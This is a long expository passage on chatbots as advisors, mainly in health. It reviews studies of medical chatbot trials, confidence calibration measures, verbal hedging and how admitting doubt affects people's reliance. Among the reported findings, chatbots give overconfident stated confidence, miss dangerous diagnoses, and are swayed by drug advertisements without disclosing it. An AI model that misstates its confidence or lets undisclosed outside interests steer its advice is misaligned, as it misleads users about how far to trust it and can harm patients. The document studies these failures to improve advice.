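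A frightened or exhausted patient may not want to think about the outcomes at all, even for long enough to answer one question. Cancer patients interviewed for *Participative development and evaluation of a communication skills–training program for oncologists* mostly agreed with the principles of shared decision-making. They thought the three-talk model gave a consultation a useful structure but might disturb the flow of conversation. Before starting on the odds, an advisor can ask how much the person wants to discuss.

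### What happened when the advisor was a chatbot

To compare the right options, an advisor first needs the relevant facts about the person. The Oxford experiment with medical chatbots, described earlier, shows how this can fail. In *Reliability of LLMs as medical assistants for the general public*, Bean, Payne and colleagues gave 1,298 UK adults one or two of ten invented cases between August and October 2024. Participants chose a next step on a five-point scale, from staying at home to calling an ambulance, and listed the conditions they had in mind. Three doctors had agreed on the right next step for each case, and four others had listed the relevant conditions.

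The researchers randomly assigned participants to use one of three language models (GPT-4o, Llama 3 or Command R+) or to a control group that could use any method they normally would at home. Most of the control group used internet searches or their own knowledge.

When the models received the full text of a case, they named a relevant condition 94.9% of the time and chose the right next step 56.3% of the time. People using the same models named a relevant condition only about a third of the time and chose the right next step 43% of the time. The control group did about as well as the chatbot users on the next step, but had 1.76 times their odds of naming a relevant condition. If a third of the chatbot users named one, about 47% of the control group did.

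A relevant condition came up in 66% to 73% of the chats, depending on the model, compared with over 90% of the time when the models had the full case. Bean and colleagues read 30 of the chats and found that 16 began with only part of the necessary information. In seven of those 16, the user mentioned more symptoms later, sometimes because the model asked. Doctors interview patients because patients often don't know which symptoms matter, and these models asked too few questions.

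Chatbot advice could also be poor when participants reported important symptoms. The Star's *Health advice from AI Chatbots is frequently wrong, study shows* (2026) quotes a participant who told GPT-4o about a terrible headache, a stiff neck and pain from light. The chatbot suggested a migraine or tension headache and recommended resting in a dark room, although those symptoms together can indicate meningitis or bleeding around the brain.

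The larger loss came after the chatbot had mentioned a relevant condition, which happened in about two-thirds of chats, while only about a third of participants' final answers included one. The chatbots suggested an average of 2.21 conditions per chat, of which 34% were correct. Participants' final lists were 39% correct, barely better than if they had chosen at random from the chatbot's suggestions. To fix this, the chatbot would have to explain which possibility was most likely or most dangerous, and why, in addition to asking more questions.

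The participants were not ill and only read about symptoms such as a headache. Someone in real pain might describe it more fully, or might be too distressed to describe it well. The cases also had an agreed right answer, so the trial tested whether chatbots can help people with the medical facts, but not whether they can help people choose according to their values.

### Retests with newer models

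OpenAI objected to the age of the model in the trial and argued that it had since corrected some of the problems. Bean and colleagues accept that newer models will probably score higher on medical tests, but doubt whether those gains will carry over to conversations with real users.

For *LLMs for Medical Consultation Are Evaluated Too Late* (2026), Hua, Ayubcha and colleagues tested that year's models from OpenAI, Google and Anthropic on four scripted cases in July. They chose the models to approximate the companies' consumer chatbots. Each case began with a vague message that sounded harmless or left out most of the facts, such as "throwing up feel sick maybe food poisoning". That patient turned out to have diabetes and to have skipped an insulin injection, a combination that can be fatal.

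The models asked questions, but usually after they had started giving advice. Of the 12 first replies, one for each combination of case and model, 9 gave home-care advice before the patient had answered anything. Eight asked at least three questions relevant to how urgent the problem was. None of the three models asked the vomiting patient about long-term illness or regular medicines in its first reply. Early advice isn't always unsafe, but a patient who reads about bland food and rest may close the chat before reaching the questions.

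A short instruction to ask questions first changed most of this. With it, none of the 12 first replies gave home-care advice, and all asked at least three relevant questions. The models also wrote a summary for a clinician in 10 of the 12 conversations, compared with none without the instruction. But only one of the three models asked the vomiting patient about illness or medicines at the start. The study ran each combination once and had only four cases, so the counts are rough. They still suggest that part of the problem is how companies instruct their chatbots, which is much easier to change than a model's knowledge.

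Researchers disagree about how to test such models fairly. In a study from Mount Sinai, a hospital system in New York, a chatbot treated 52% of emergencies as less serious than they were, according to KIOS. OpenAI objected that the study did not reflect how people use ChatGPT. Fraile Navarro, Magrabi and Coiera (2026) support that objection in *Evaluation format, not model capability, drives triage failure*. They note that the Mount Sinai researchers made the model choose one of four lettered answers and stopped it from asking clarifying questions. They gave five newer models 17 scenarios, both in that exam style and as messages a patient might write, and attributed the failures to the exam format.

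This is a reasonable defence of what the models know. But the models Hua and colleagues tested could have asked questions before giving advice, and mostly did not.

Both newer studies used written messages instead of real users, which limits them as retests of the Oxford trial. Bean and colleagues also repeated their own experiment with a language model playing the patient. The simulated patients named a relevant condition 60.7% of the time, far more often than the human participants. Across cases, their scores were unrelated to the human scores for naming conditions and only weakly related for choosing the next step. A model that does well with simulated patients may therefore still do badly with people.

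### Using a chatbot as a decision aid

The Cochrane results may not apply to chatbots. The review's search ended in March 2022, before the release of ChatGPT, and it covered aids with content that experts could check in advance. Cochrane also describes decision aids as a supplement to a consultation with a clinician.

Unlike a pamphlet, a chatbot can answer questions, adjust the odds to the person's own risk, ask what matters to them and continue the conversation after they have thought overnight. People also seem willing to answer its questions. *Towards Better Health Conversations* (Webster, Virmani and colleagues, 2025) describes four Google studies with 163 participants in total. Participants valued a chatbot that asked about their circumstances, even when this delayed the answer by several turns. In a randomised comparison, they rated a version designed to ask such questions as more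 helpful and relevant than an ordinary one. These ratings don't show that the advice was more accurate, and in the GPT-3 study described earlier, people rated inaccurate replies about as highly as doctors' replies.

A chatbot's advice also varies more than a pamphlet's, especially where experts disagree. The Russian technology site iXBT, in *ИИ-модели проверили на медицинских рекомендациях* (2026), reports a study that gave six commercial models 225 medical scenarios three times each. The models recommended unnecessary tests or treatment 5.4% of the time and wrongly advised against necessary care 0.6% of the time. Most of the unnecessary tests were thyroid ultrasounds and routine ECGs. Two US medical associations give conflicting guidance on small thyroid lumps. In the same disputed cases, one model recommended the unnecessary test less than 10% of the time and another 80% of the time. A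 user who asks only one model gets a confident recommendation and may never learn that there was a choice, which is the first thing team talk is supposed to explain.

Outside interests can also influence which option a chatbot recommends. HealthDay's *AI Health Advice Can Be Influenced By Drug Advertising, Study Warns* (2026) describes an experiment with 12 models and 33 medical scenarios. When a labelled drug advertisement appeared just before the case, the models chose the advertised drug 48% of the time, compared with 35% without it. Only 30% of their responses mentioned the advertisement as a reason. The advertisements did not lead the models to recommend drugs that lacked supporting evidence, so a doctor checking the answers might find nothing wrong. But the advertisements sometimes determined the choice between reasonable drugs, which should depend on the patient's preferences.

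Chatbots may be safer when they prepare people to talk with a doctor. TechTarget's *Google AI chatbot performs well in primary care settings* reports a study of 98 patients who used AMIE, a medical chatbot from Google, before an urgent appointment at a Boston hospital's primary care practice in 2025. AMIE asked about their symptoms and medical history, suggested possible diagnoses and wrote a summary for the doctor. Clinicians monitored the chats and never had to stop one for safety, though they recorded one invented statement and clarified medical points in five cases. The reported results include no comparison group, and 98 patients are too few to reveal rare but serious mistakes.

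In 44 of the cases, the doctor could read the conversation before meeting the patient. For a decision like the one about the preventive medicine, the chatbot could explain the odds before the appointment and ask how the patient would weigh the side effect against a heart attack. The doctor could then check whether the patient belongs to the group that benefits, and begin the appointment by discussing the patient's answer.

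## Calibration and the gap between what a model knows and what people think it knows

In the medicine example, the threshold for *h* was 0.48 because the chatbot was 80% confident that the user belonged to the group that benefits. If the chatbot is right in only 65% of the cases where it claims 80% confidence, the threshold should be 0.39, and a user with an *h* of 0.45 who does the arithmetic correctly will still accept a medicine they should decline. Stating a confidence level helps only if the number is roughly right and the user understands it roughly as intended.

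### Calibration and discrimination

An advisor is well calibrated if about 80% of the answers it gives with 80% confidence are right, and likewise at every other level. To measure this, researchers sort answers into bins by confidence and compare each bin's average confidence with the share of its answers that are right. The expected calibration error (ECE) is the average gap, weighted by the number of answers in each bin:

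ECE = Σ (*n*ₘ / *N*) × |accuracyₘ − confidenceₘ|

Here *n*ₘ is the number of answers in bin *m*, and *N* is the total. The table applies the formula to 100 answers from an invented chatbot.

| Stated confidence | Answers | Right | Share right | Gap | Contribution to ECE |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 60% | 20 | 14 | 70% | 10 points | 2.0 |
| 80% | 30 | 21 | 70% | 10 points | 3.0 |
| 95% | 50 | 40 | 80% | 15 points | 7.5 |

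The ECE is 12.5 points, or 0.125. The formula ignores the direction of each gap, so it doesn't show that this chatbot is underconfident at 60% and overconfident above that. Overconfidence, the average confidence minus the overall accuracy, is 83.5% − 75% = 8.5 points.

Discrimination is the ability to tell correct advice from incorrect advice, case by case. An advisor that states 70% confidence every time and is right 70% of the time has an expected calibration error (ECE) of zero, but its confidence doesn't help users tell its good advice from its bad. An advisor that gives 60% confidence to every right answer and 55% to every wrong one is badly calibrated, but a user who noticed the pattern could avoid all of its mistakes.

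The usual measure of discrimination is the area under the curve (AUC), which is the chance that a randomly chosen right answer has higher confidence than a randomly chosen wrong one, with ties counting as half. A score of 0.5 is no better than chance, and 1 is perfect. The chatbot in the table scores only 0.57, partly because it gave 95% confidence to 10 of its 25 wrong answers.

People need calibration when they must decide on the spot, because they use the stated probability directly to weigh their options. If they have time to check a few answers, they need discrimination to choose which ones.

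### Internal, worded and inferred confidence

A language model writes by assigning probabilities to possible next words. On a multiple-choice question, researchers can measure its internal confidence by reading off the probability it gave each answer. They can also ask the same question many times and count how often the answers agree. Neither measure guarantees accuracy, since a model can give the same wrong answer every time.

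Chatbot users normally see only the worded confidence, which may be a number, a phrase such as "I'm fairly sure", or a flat statement with no hedge. From this they form an inferred confidence, their own estimate of how likely the answer is to be right. In Bittel's *AI Chatbots Remain Overconfident*, the psychologist Danny Oppenheimer points out that people read doubt from another person's furrowed brow or slow reply, and that a chatbot offers fewer such cues.

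In *What Large Language Models Know and What People Think They Know*, Steyvers, Tejeda and colleagues (2024) compared models' internal confidence in their answers with the confidence people inferred, in experiments with 301 US residents. GPT-3.5 and PaLM 2, a Google model, answered multiple-choice questions on academic subjects, and a small version of GPT-4o answered trivia questions. Each participant saw 40 questions with a model's answers and estimated the chance that each answer was right, without seeing the model's internal confidence. The table shows the results for the 122 people who read the models' default explanations.

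| Model | AUC of internal confidence | AUC of people's estimates |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-3.5 | 0.75 | 0.59 |
| PaLM 2 | 0.75 | 0.60 |
| GPT-4o (small version) | 0.78 | 0.59 |

The models' internal confidence separated right answers from wrong ones fairly well, while people reading the explanations did only slightly better than chance. Steyvers and colleagues call this difference the discrimination gap. They also found a calibration gap, meaning that people's estimates had a larger expected calibration error (ECE) than the models' internal confidence did. With GPT-3.5, people's ECE was about 0.29, whether or not they considered themselves knowledgeable about the topic. On the multiple-choice questions, the error came mainly from overestimating the models' accuracy.

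The choice of questions may explain part of this overestimate. The researchers deliberately included many questions on which the models had low confidence, so the models were right only 50% to 63% of the time. Participants who were used to better answers had no way of knowing this. The choice of questions explains the discrimination gap less well, because AUC doesn't depend on whether people's estimates are too high overall.

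### Longer explanations and matched wording

The other 179 participants saw rewritten explanations that varied in length and stated confidence ("not sure", "somewhat sure" or "sure"). People's estimates closely followed the stated confidence. They also rose with length, although the extra text did not help people spot mistakes. With GPT-3.5, long explanations typically had 115 words and short ones 34, while the briefest version had about nine and contained only the answer and the stated confidence. Across the three models, people's AUC was 0.54 with long explanations and 0.57 with the briefest version, a difference that could easily be chance.

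Steyvers and colleagues then kept only the responses where the wording happened to match the internal confidence, such as "not sure" when it was low. In this subset, both gaps were smaller than with the default explanations. This is good evidence that people can use honest wording, but it only simulates a chatbot whose wording always matches its internal confidence. No participant used such a chatbot, so none could learn that its hedges were worth attending to.

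Matched wording did not make people's own answers to the multiple-choice questions more accurate. Participants chose the model's answer 82% of the time. When they chose a different one, they were right 33% of the time, while the model was right on 39% of those questions. They could recognise a doubtful answer but didn't know a better one. Outside the laboratory, people can look up the answer or ask someone else, so a warning should help more there than it did in this experiment.

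Steyvers and colleagues suggest two reasons why default explanations sound too confident. First, developers train models on people's ratings of replies, and people tend to prefer long, detailed ones. Second, once a model has written an answer, the most probable continuation may be text that supports it. *Reported Confidence in LLMs Tracks Commitment More Than Correctness* (2026) offers some support for the second idea. In nearly every combination of model and test, stated confidence predicted whether the model would decline to answer better than it predicted whether the answer was right. On one test, a model gave 100% confidence in 98.6% of its valid responses.

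A model often contains a better estimate of its own accuracy than the confidence it states. *Closing the Confidence-Faithfulness Gap in Large Language Models* (2026) describes a method that reads this internal estimate and steers the stated confidence to match it, which cut calibration error by a factor of four to seven. The method is available to developers but not to chatbot users.

### How well current models state their confidence

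The models in these experiments are now several years old, and newer ones vary widely. In *Confidence Calibration in Large Language Models* (Michael, BenShushan and colleagues, 2026), 11 models, mostly from 2024 and 2025, averaged 88% confidence and were right 79% of the time. Like people, they tended to be overconfident on hard questions and underconfident on easy ones.

One test by Michael and colleagues resembles medical advice because nobody could know the answer for certain. Given a person's sex and current age, the models guessed the age at death and gave the chance that the guess was within 1, 5, 10 or 20 years. The researchers compared these figures with US life tables. For a guess within one year, the models' average confidence was 34%, but the true chance was about 10%. Models that reason through a problem before answering did much better over the whole test, with an average expected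 calibration error (ECE) of 0.04, compared with 0.15 for the others. OpenAI's o3 had an average confidence of 54.1%, and the true chance averaged 54.2%. Claude Haiku 3, an older model, had an average confidence of 80%, but the true chance averaged 53%.

ffrench-Constant, Huang and colleagues (2026), in *ConfidenceBench*, put 200 four-choice questions to 15 models, including some from early 2026. They used the Brier score, which is the average of (*p* − *y*)², where *p* is the stated confidence and *y* is 1 for a right answer and 0 for a wrong one. Lower is better. Someone who guesses at random and always gives 25% confidence has perfect calibration and scores 0.1875, because the Brier score also rewards discrimination and accuracy.

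Claude Opus 4.6 and Gemini 3.1 Pro did best, at 0.103. A human volunteer with internet access and one minute per question scored 0.105, but one person is a weak benchmark. Five of the 15 models did worse than the random guesser. Gemini 3.1 Flash-Lite, a smaller model that was among Google's newest in the test, did worst, at 0.367. ffrench-Constant and colleagues stress that the most accurate model was not the best calibrated, but the top two calibration scores were equal to three decimal places. The five models that did worse than the random guesser are better evidence that a model can answer reasonably well and still state its confidence badly.

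*Clean Scores, Buried Evidence, and Confident Wrong* (Sánchez, September 2026) compared more recent models on questions about invented financial and insurance documents. When OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol had only the relevant documents, it gave a confidence of at least 90% for all 123 of its answers. Its average confidence was 98.5%, but 83% of the answers were right, and the confidence figures would have given a user almost no indication of which 17% were wrong. The confidence given by Anthropic's Claude Fable 5 varied more. Among answers where it gave at least 90%, its average confidence was 94.5% and 95% were right. Among those where it gave 80% to 89%, 65% were right. When irrelevant documents were mixed in, 89% of the answers in the group with at least 90% confidence were right, at an average confidence of 93.5%.

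The study used only 41 questions, each run three times, and its single author works for a company. His automatic marking rejected some correct answers because of how they were written, so GPT-5.6 Sol's overconfidence is probably smaller than it appears. Still, confidence scores that are nearly the same for every answer cannot separate right answers from wrong ones well, whatever the model's true accuracy.

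All these tests used questions with a checkable answer. Nobody can calculate an ECE for advice on whether to leave a job, because there are no agreed right answers to check the advice against.

### Doubt expressed in words

Most people don't ask a chatbot for a percentage, so its wording matters more. For *Can Large Language Models Express Uncertainty Like Human?*, Tao, Yeh and colleagues (2025) had people rate how confident thousands of hedged sentences sounded, and trained a small program to score new ones. They then tested models on hard factual questions. The table shows the AUC for three ways of asking, with "I don't know" counted as zero confidence.

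| Model | Ordinary question | Told to hedge when unsure | Asked for a number |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5 | 0.50 | 0.53 | 0.72 |
| GPT-5 mini | 0.76 | 0.81 | 0.81 |
| Claude Sonnet 4 | 0.62 | 0.82 | 0.49 |
| Llama 4 Maverick | 0.50 | 0.57 | 0.56 |

With an ordinary question, GPT-5's wording didn't indicate whether it was right. Asking for a number made GPT-5's confidence more informative but made Claude Sonnet 4's no better than chance, while telling the model to hedge had nearly the opposite effect. Bittel quotes the psychologist Trent Cash, who recommends asking chatbots how confident they are and says a low answer is a good reason for distrust. That is sensible, but the table suggests that a high answer may mean little, and users can't easily find out which form of the question works with their chatbot.

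Developers can train a model to hedge more faithfully. *Teaching Language Models to Faithfully Express their Uncertainty* (Eikema, Ilia and colleagues, 2025) measured how closely a model's wording matches its internal confidence, on a scale where 1 is a perfect match and 0.5 means the two are unrelated. Three small open models scored 0.52 or 0.53, and only 0.55 to 0.59 when asked to express doubt. Training them on their own answers, with hedges chosen to match how consistently they gave each answer, raised the score to as much as 0.79. For the largest of the three, the training lowered accuracy by at most 3.6 points. *Reinforcement Learning with Metacognitive Feedback Elicits Faithful Uncertainty Expression in LLMs* (2026) reports about 0.82 for two other small models after a different kind of training. It is unclear how far any company has applied such methods to its commercial chatbot.

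A chatbot's hedges could still be useful if it used each phrase consistently, even in an unusual sense. If "perhaps" always went with an internal confidence of 90%, a regular user could learn to read it that way. Liu and Cohan (2026), in *Can LLMs Use Linguistic Uncertainty Markers to Reliably Reflect Intrinsic Confidence?*, tested 13 models for this consistency. They calculated the average internal confidence behind each phrase on one set of questions, then used it to predict internal confidence on others. For GPT-5, the typical error was 0.11 on similar questions but 0.26 on different kinds. Gemini 3.1 Pro did better, at 0.08 and 0.12, but its phrases all stood for nearly the same level of confidence. A user who has learned what "I think" means in a chatbot's answers about history may therefore misread it in an answer about medicine.

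### Learning to correct for a miscalibrated advisor

People learn more easily from confidence expressed as a number than as a phrase. In *Learning to Trust*, Li and Steyvers (2026) tested whether people can learn with practice to correct for a miscalibrated AI. In each of 50 trials, 200 participants watched moving coloured dots for one second, then saw an AI's guess at the most common colour and how confident the AI was. They judged whether the AI was right and got immediate feedback. There were equal numbers of each colour, so people could do well only by learning how the AI's confidence related to its accuracy.

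The researchers randomly assigned participants to one of four AIs, each right half the time. The overconfident AI typically gave 88% confidence when it was right and 50% when it was wrong, so the best strategy was to reject any advice with confidence below about 75%. The reversed AI gave higher confidence when it was wrong.

| AI's confidence | Accuracy, trials 1–10 | Accuracy, trials 41–50 |
|---|---|---|
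| Standard | 62% | 86% |
| Overconfident | 55% | 87% |
| Underconfident | 62% | 88% |
| Reversed | 42% | 69% |

People learned to correct for overconfidence as well as they learned the standard scale, but the reversed scale was much harder to learn. In the last 20 trials, 44% of people with the reversed scale were still right at most 60% of the time, compared with less than 15% in each of the other groups.

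To describe what people learned, Li and Steyvers used an equation that turns the stated confidence *c* into the accuracy *v* that a person perceives:

log(*v* / (1 − *v*)) = *b* + *w* × log(*c* / (1 − *c*))

The fraction *c* / (1 − *c*) is the odds, so 80% confidence means odds of 4 to 1. The person's baseline trust is *b*, and *w* is how strongly they respond to changes in confidence. Someone with *b* = 0 and *w* = 1 takes every confidence figure at face value.

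The average starting values were *b* = 0.60 and *w* = 0.69. At these values, a person reads a stated 20% as about 41%, 50% as 65%, and 90% as 89%. They take high confidence almost literally but largely ignore a warning that the AI is probably wrong. If this also holds for chatbots, an accurate "20%" will deter fewer people than it should.

Individuals varied widely, with standard deviations of 0.56 for *b* and 1.8 for *w*. At the average *b*, a person whose *w* is one standard deviation above the mean reads 20% as about 5%. A person whose *w* is one standard deviation below the mean has a negative *w* and reads 20% as about 90%. Some of this variation is probably noise in the estimates, because taken literally it implies that about a third of people start out treating higher confidence as a sign of error, which is hard to believe.

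In the model, people update both numbers after each trial in proportion to how wrong they were. Suppose someone with the average starting values sees the overconfident AI give 90% and be wrong. They had read the 90% as 89%, so their error is 0.89. At the learning rates Li and Steyvers estimated for that group, *b* falls from 0.60 to about 0.19 and *w* from 0.69 to 0.59. The person now reads 90% as about 82%, and 50% as 55% instead of 65%. If the AI had been right, *b* would have risen by only about 0.03. People therefore learn the most from the AI's confident mistakes, provided they find out about them.

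### Why ordinary advice teaches so little

People who ask for advice often don't find out whether it was right. A programmer who runs a chatbot's code learns within seconds whether it works, much like the participants in the dots experiment. The user in the preventive medicine example waits ten years, and even then their outcome is only weak evidence of whether the chatbot was right about them.

Feedback also has to come often. Even if someone always learned the outcome, they would need about 30 to 40 answers given with 80% confidence to begin to tell a chatbot that is right 80% of the time from one that is right 65% of the time. Few people ask that many comparable questions about their health. Advice on other subjects may not help, because calibration varies with difficulty. The company may also replace the model before the user has learned how much to trust its stated confidence.

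The dots experiment also made the pattern unusually easy to learn. An ideal observer who knew the confidence scale could have judged the AI correctly 97% of the time. Participants had no knowledge of their own to weigh against the AI's, so they could concentrate on its stated confidence. If a chatbot states 98% confidence in nearly every answer, experience can teach users to trust all of its answers less, but not which ones to doubt.

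Li and Steyvers suggest that if people can learn to correct for miscalibration, designers may be able to tolerate more of it and focus on other goals. This may be reasonable for a tool whose users quickly see whether its advice worked, such as a coding assistant. For medical or financial advice, the company is much better placed than users to make the correction, since it can test a model on thousands of questions with known answers before anyone relies on it.

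## What happens when an advisor admits doubt

When a chatbot writes "I'm not sure", people might reject more of its wrong advice while still accepting its right advice, or they might accept less of all its advice. Acceptance of wrong advice falls in both cases, so an experiment that measures only that can't distinguish them.

Suppose a chatbot gives 100 answers, 80 of them right, and users accept 90% of both the right and the wrong ones, or 72 right answers and 18 wrong ones. If hedging lowers the acceptance rate for wrong answers to 50% and leaves the rate for right ones unchanged, users accept 72 right answers and 10 wrong ones. If hedging lowers the rate for all answers to 50%, users still accept 10 wrong answers but only 40 right ones. The useful measure is therefore the gap between the acceptance rates for right and wrong answers, which is 40 percentage points in the first hedging case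 and zero in the second.

### Confident human advisors

People often assume that an advisor who sounds more confident knows more. *Are People More or Less Likely to Follow Advice…?* (Gaertig and Simmons, 2023) cites experiments by Sah, Moore and MacCoun and by Tenney and colleagues as evidence that people prefer overconfident advisors to well-calibrated ones, at least when they can't easily find out how accurate the advisors have been. Chatbot users are usually in that position, so a company that makes its chatbot admit doubt could lose users to a rival whose chatbot doesn't.

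People can prefer a confident advisor without preferring certain advice. In an earlier paper, *Do People Inherently Dislike Uncertain Advice?* (2018), Gaertig and Simmons report 11 studies in which 4,806 people received advice about an uncertain event. Participants rated advisors who said they were "not sure" below confident ones, but did not mark advisors down for giving a range, stating a probability or calling one result "more likely" than another. When they had to choose between two advisors, they tended to pick the one whose advice was uncertain. *Why Uncertain Advice Might Be Better Than Overconfidence*, an article from the University of Chicago's Booth School of Business, reports one exception. Participants disliked it when an advisor who seemed confident added "probably".

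People don't always follow the advice of an advisor they like, so the 2023 paper measured whether they followed it. Across 12 studies, 17,615 people made predictions, mostly about sports, and then saw a prediction that usually came from a statistical model. Some saw only a best guess, such as a total of 45 points in a football game. Others also read that there was a 75% chance of a total between 30 and 60. In most of the studies, participants then chose whether to submit their own prediction or the advisor's for a possible bonus. Those who saw the range chose the advisor's prediction about 3 percentage points more often.

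The range made people slightly more likely to accept advice, by about the same amount whether the advice was good or random, so it didn't make them more selective. It could hardly have done so, because within each sports study the range was equally wide for every game and didn't show which predictions to doubt. Gaertig and Simmons suggest that people may use a range to check their own guess. Someone who had guessed 70 points would see from the range that this was unlikely, and might defer to the model.

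### "There is a 70% chance" and "I am not sure"

When a forecaster says "There is a 70% chance of rain," she is making a claim about tomorrow's weather. She can be completely confident in it, and a better forecaster might give the same number, so her listeners should probably take an umbrella. If she says "I am not sure whether it will rain," she is describing what she knows. Someone else may know more, so her listeners should look at another forecast.

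People penalise only some expressions of doubt, perhaps because a probability sounds like the result of expert work, whereas "I'm not sure" suggests that the work is missing. Referring to oneself may also make a claim less credible even when it expresses no doubt, as the title of *"I am certain" is less credible than "It is certain"* (2024) indicates.

A chatbot's advice often involves both kinds of doubt, as in the preventive medicine example. If the chatbot merges them into "this will probably help", the user doesn't learn that a test could settle one of them.

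### First-person hedges from a chatbot

Small changes in wording strongly affect whether people rely on an AI's answer. Zhou, Hwang and colleagues measured this for dozens of phrases in *Relying on the Unreliable* (2024). People relied on answers that began "I'm not sure, maybe it's" 4% of the time, "I'm pretty sure it's" 52% of the time, and "I am certain it's" 96% of the time. All the percentages are multiples of four, so each is probably based on only about 25 responses, but differences this large are unlikely to be due to chance. The results show that people notice hedges, but not whether hedges improve decisions.

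In *I'm Not Sure, But…*, Kim, Liao and colleagues (2024) tested how people respond when an AI admits doubt, using an experiment whose analysis plan they published in advance. The 404 participants answered medical questions, some with the help of a fictional AI search engine. When its answers began with first-person hedges such as "I'm not sure, but…", people had less confidence in the system, agreed with it less often and gave more accurate answers themselves. An exploratory analysis suggested that accuracy rose because people accepted fewer of the system's wrong answers, though they still accepted some.

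Impersonal hedges such as "It's not clear, but…" had similar but weaker effects that were not statistically significant. The difference between the two wordings may be due to chance, so this doesn't establish that first-person hedges work better. The pattern does fit the finding that people rate human advisors lower when they say they aren't sure. Microsoft now includes first-person hedges in its guidance for designers of AI products, and warns that attempts to reduce over-reliance can backfire.

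### Hedges in the wrong places

Admitting doubt can backfire when the advisor expresses it about answers that don't warrant it. Poelitz, Doshi-Velez and Lindley (2026), in *Referential Uncertainty in Human-AI Collaboration*, studied a puzzle that a person and an AI solve together. The person sees the finished pattern and describes each piece, and the AI picks from 24 pieces that the person can't see. A description such as "the pink spiral" might fit two of them. The researchers showed 210 people recorded conversations from the puzzle, each ending with one of the AI's replies, and asked whether they would accept the AI's move, undo it, ask about it or give a more precise instruction.

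The AI, GPT-4.1, had picked the right piece in only about 36% of these moves. Each participant saw one of five versions.

| What participants saw | Accepted right moves | Accepted wrong moves | Gap |
|---|---|---|---|
| The AI's original reply | 79.0% | 78.3% | 0.7 points |
| Reply plus a precise description of the piece | 78.6% | 57.1% | 21.5 points |
| Description plus hedges on wrong moves only | 73.7% | 36.4% | 37.3 points |
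| Description plus hedges based on the AI's own doubt | 60.1% | 50.2% | 10.0 points |
| Original reply plus a view of the AI's board | 64.8% | 30.1% | 34.8 points |

With the original replies, people couldn't tell right moves from wrong ones. A plain description of the chosen piece helped a lot, even without any expression of doubt, because people could compare it with what they had asked for.

Hedging only the wrong moves requires knowing the right answers, so this was an experimental device. The researchers hedged about half of the wrong moves. People accepted 34% of the hedged moves, compared with 59% when they saw the same moves with a description alone. They accepted 74% of right moves instead of 79%, a difference that could easily be chance. People can therefore respond selectively to correctly placed hedges.

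Hedges that a real system could produce did much worse. The researchers separately asked the AI how likely each piece was to be the intended one, and added a hedge when its answer was spread over many pieces. Of the 42 moves hedged this way, 29 (69%) were wrong. About 64% of all the moves were wrong, so hedges placed at random would have done almost as well.

Acceptance dropped from 87% to 49% when one of these hedges accompanied a right move, but only from 57% to 41% when one accompanied a wrong move. The smaller drop was not statistically significant. The larger one comes from just 13 moves, and the researchers did not test it separately. The hedges probably had less effect on wrong moves because the descriptions had already shown some of them to be wrong. Acceptance of the wrong moves that the AI failed to hedge was higher, at 62% instead of 56%. People may have taken the absence of a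 hedge as a sign that the move was right, though this difference is also small.

Taken at face value, these figures mean that someone who judged all 42 hedged moves would accept about five fewer wrong moves and about five fewer right ones. If both mistakes are equally costly, hedges with these effects do more good than harm only when at least 70% of them fall on errors:

0.38 / (0.38 + 0.16) = 0.70

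Here 0.38 is the drop in acceptance of right moves and 0.16 the drop for wrong ones. This is harder to achieve with a more accurate advisor. If a chatbot is right 80% of the time and hedges 50 answers at random, 40 of the hedges fall on right answers. With the same drops in acceptance, people would turn down about 15 right answers and fewer than two wrong ones. The calculation doesn't apply directly to the puzzle, where someone who didn't accept a right move could ask the AI about it and lose only a moment.

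Poelitz and colleagues conclude that poorly aimed hedges can do more harm than good. That is plausible, but the group with the AI's own hedges was not detectably worse at telling right moves from wrong ones than the group with descriptions alone, though it was clearly worse than the group with perfectly aimed hedges. All the results also concern what people said they would do in a recorded conversation.

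Another part of the study shows why it is hard to get models to hedge when they are likely to be wrong. GPT-4.1 and two newer models, GPT-5 and GPT-5.5, all expressed more doubt when the instructions were vaguer. But when the researchers added pieces that looked like the intended one, errors rose from 19% to 50% while the models' doubt barely changed. The models often chose a wrong piece with nearly as much confidence as before, instead of dividing their confidence among the similar ones. If medical chatbots behave the same way, they may fail to hedge when a dangerous illness closely resembles a common one.

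### Doubt about a word, a step or the whole answer

A long answer can contain one shaky claim among ten sound ones, so marking the shaky part seems better than casting doubt on the whole answer. *Not All Uncertainty Is Equal* (Villavicencio, Pan and Wang, 2026) tested this with 192 people, who each answered eight difficult medical questions. An AI had answered four correctly and four incorrectly. One group saw only the AI's answers. A second also saw a single uncertainty score for each answer. A third saw a diagram of the arguments for and against the answer, with a score for each, and a fourth saw individual words shaded in red by how uncertain the AI was about them.

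Shading the words made people agree with the AI more often, 73.0% of the time compared with 67.4% for people who saw only the answers. Agreement rose about as much for wrong answers (from 51.7% to 57.3%) as for right ones (from 82.7% to 88.6%), so the shading didn't make people more selective. Perhaps they took the unshaded words as confirmed, or were impressed by the display's detail. Shading is also a doubtful guide to the truth, because it shows how probable each word was according to the model. A word can get a low probability because another would do just as well, and the words of a false claim can get high probabilities because no others fit.

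The diagram of arguments left agreement about the same but reduced checking. People who saw it opened at least one of the AI's links for 31.8% of questions, compared with 55.7% for people who saw only the answers, and searched the web for 24.7%, compared with 34.2%. They may have felt that they didn't need to check, but the diagram contained only the model's own arguments and its scores for them, so it could not replace an outside source.

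Checking less isn't always worse. People with the diagram searched for 33.9% of the questions the AI had got wrong and 15.7% of those it had got right, so their searches were fairly well targeted. Accuracy ranged from 61.7% to 65.7% across the four groups, with no detectable difference between them. The questions were hard enough that one participant who reported careful web searches and great confidence got half of them wrong. A display that encourages checking may not improve people's answers if they can't make good use of what they find.

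The experiment can't show that the level of detail caused these differences. The word shading came from the model's internal probabilities, while the other two displays used scores that the model stated. Only the diagram also presented arguments for and against. Villavicencio and colleagues defend this design as realistic, since each level of detail needs its own method. Still, a different diagram or a better measure of doubt about words might produce different results.

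### Declining to advise

An advisor with enough doubt can abstain, which means giving no answer. This removes the risk that someone will accept a bad answer, but also any help a doubtful answer would have given. Abstaining may also change how people treat the advice they do receive.

In *Learning When to Advise Human Decision Makers*, Noti and Chen (2023) asked 1,096 people to estimate how likely criminal defendants were to break the terms of their pretrial release. After making each estimate, a participant might also see an algorithm's estimate. The researchers trained a second program to predict, from the participant's estimate and the facts of the case, whether seeing the algorithm's estimate would help. The table shows the average score, which is 1 minus the squared error, so higher is better.

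| When people saw the algorithm's estimate | Score |
|---|---|
| Never | 0.719 |
| In randomly chosen cases | 0.755 |
| Always | 0.770 |
| When the program predicted it would help | 0.781 |
| Only when it was in fact more accurate than theirs | 0.825 |

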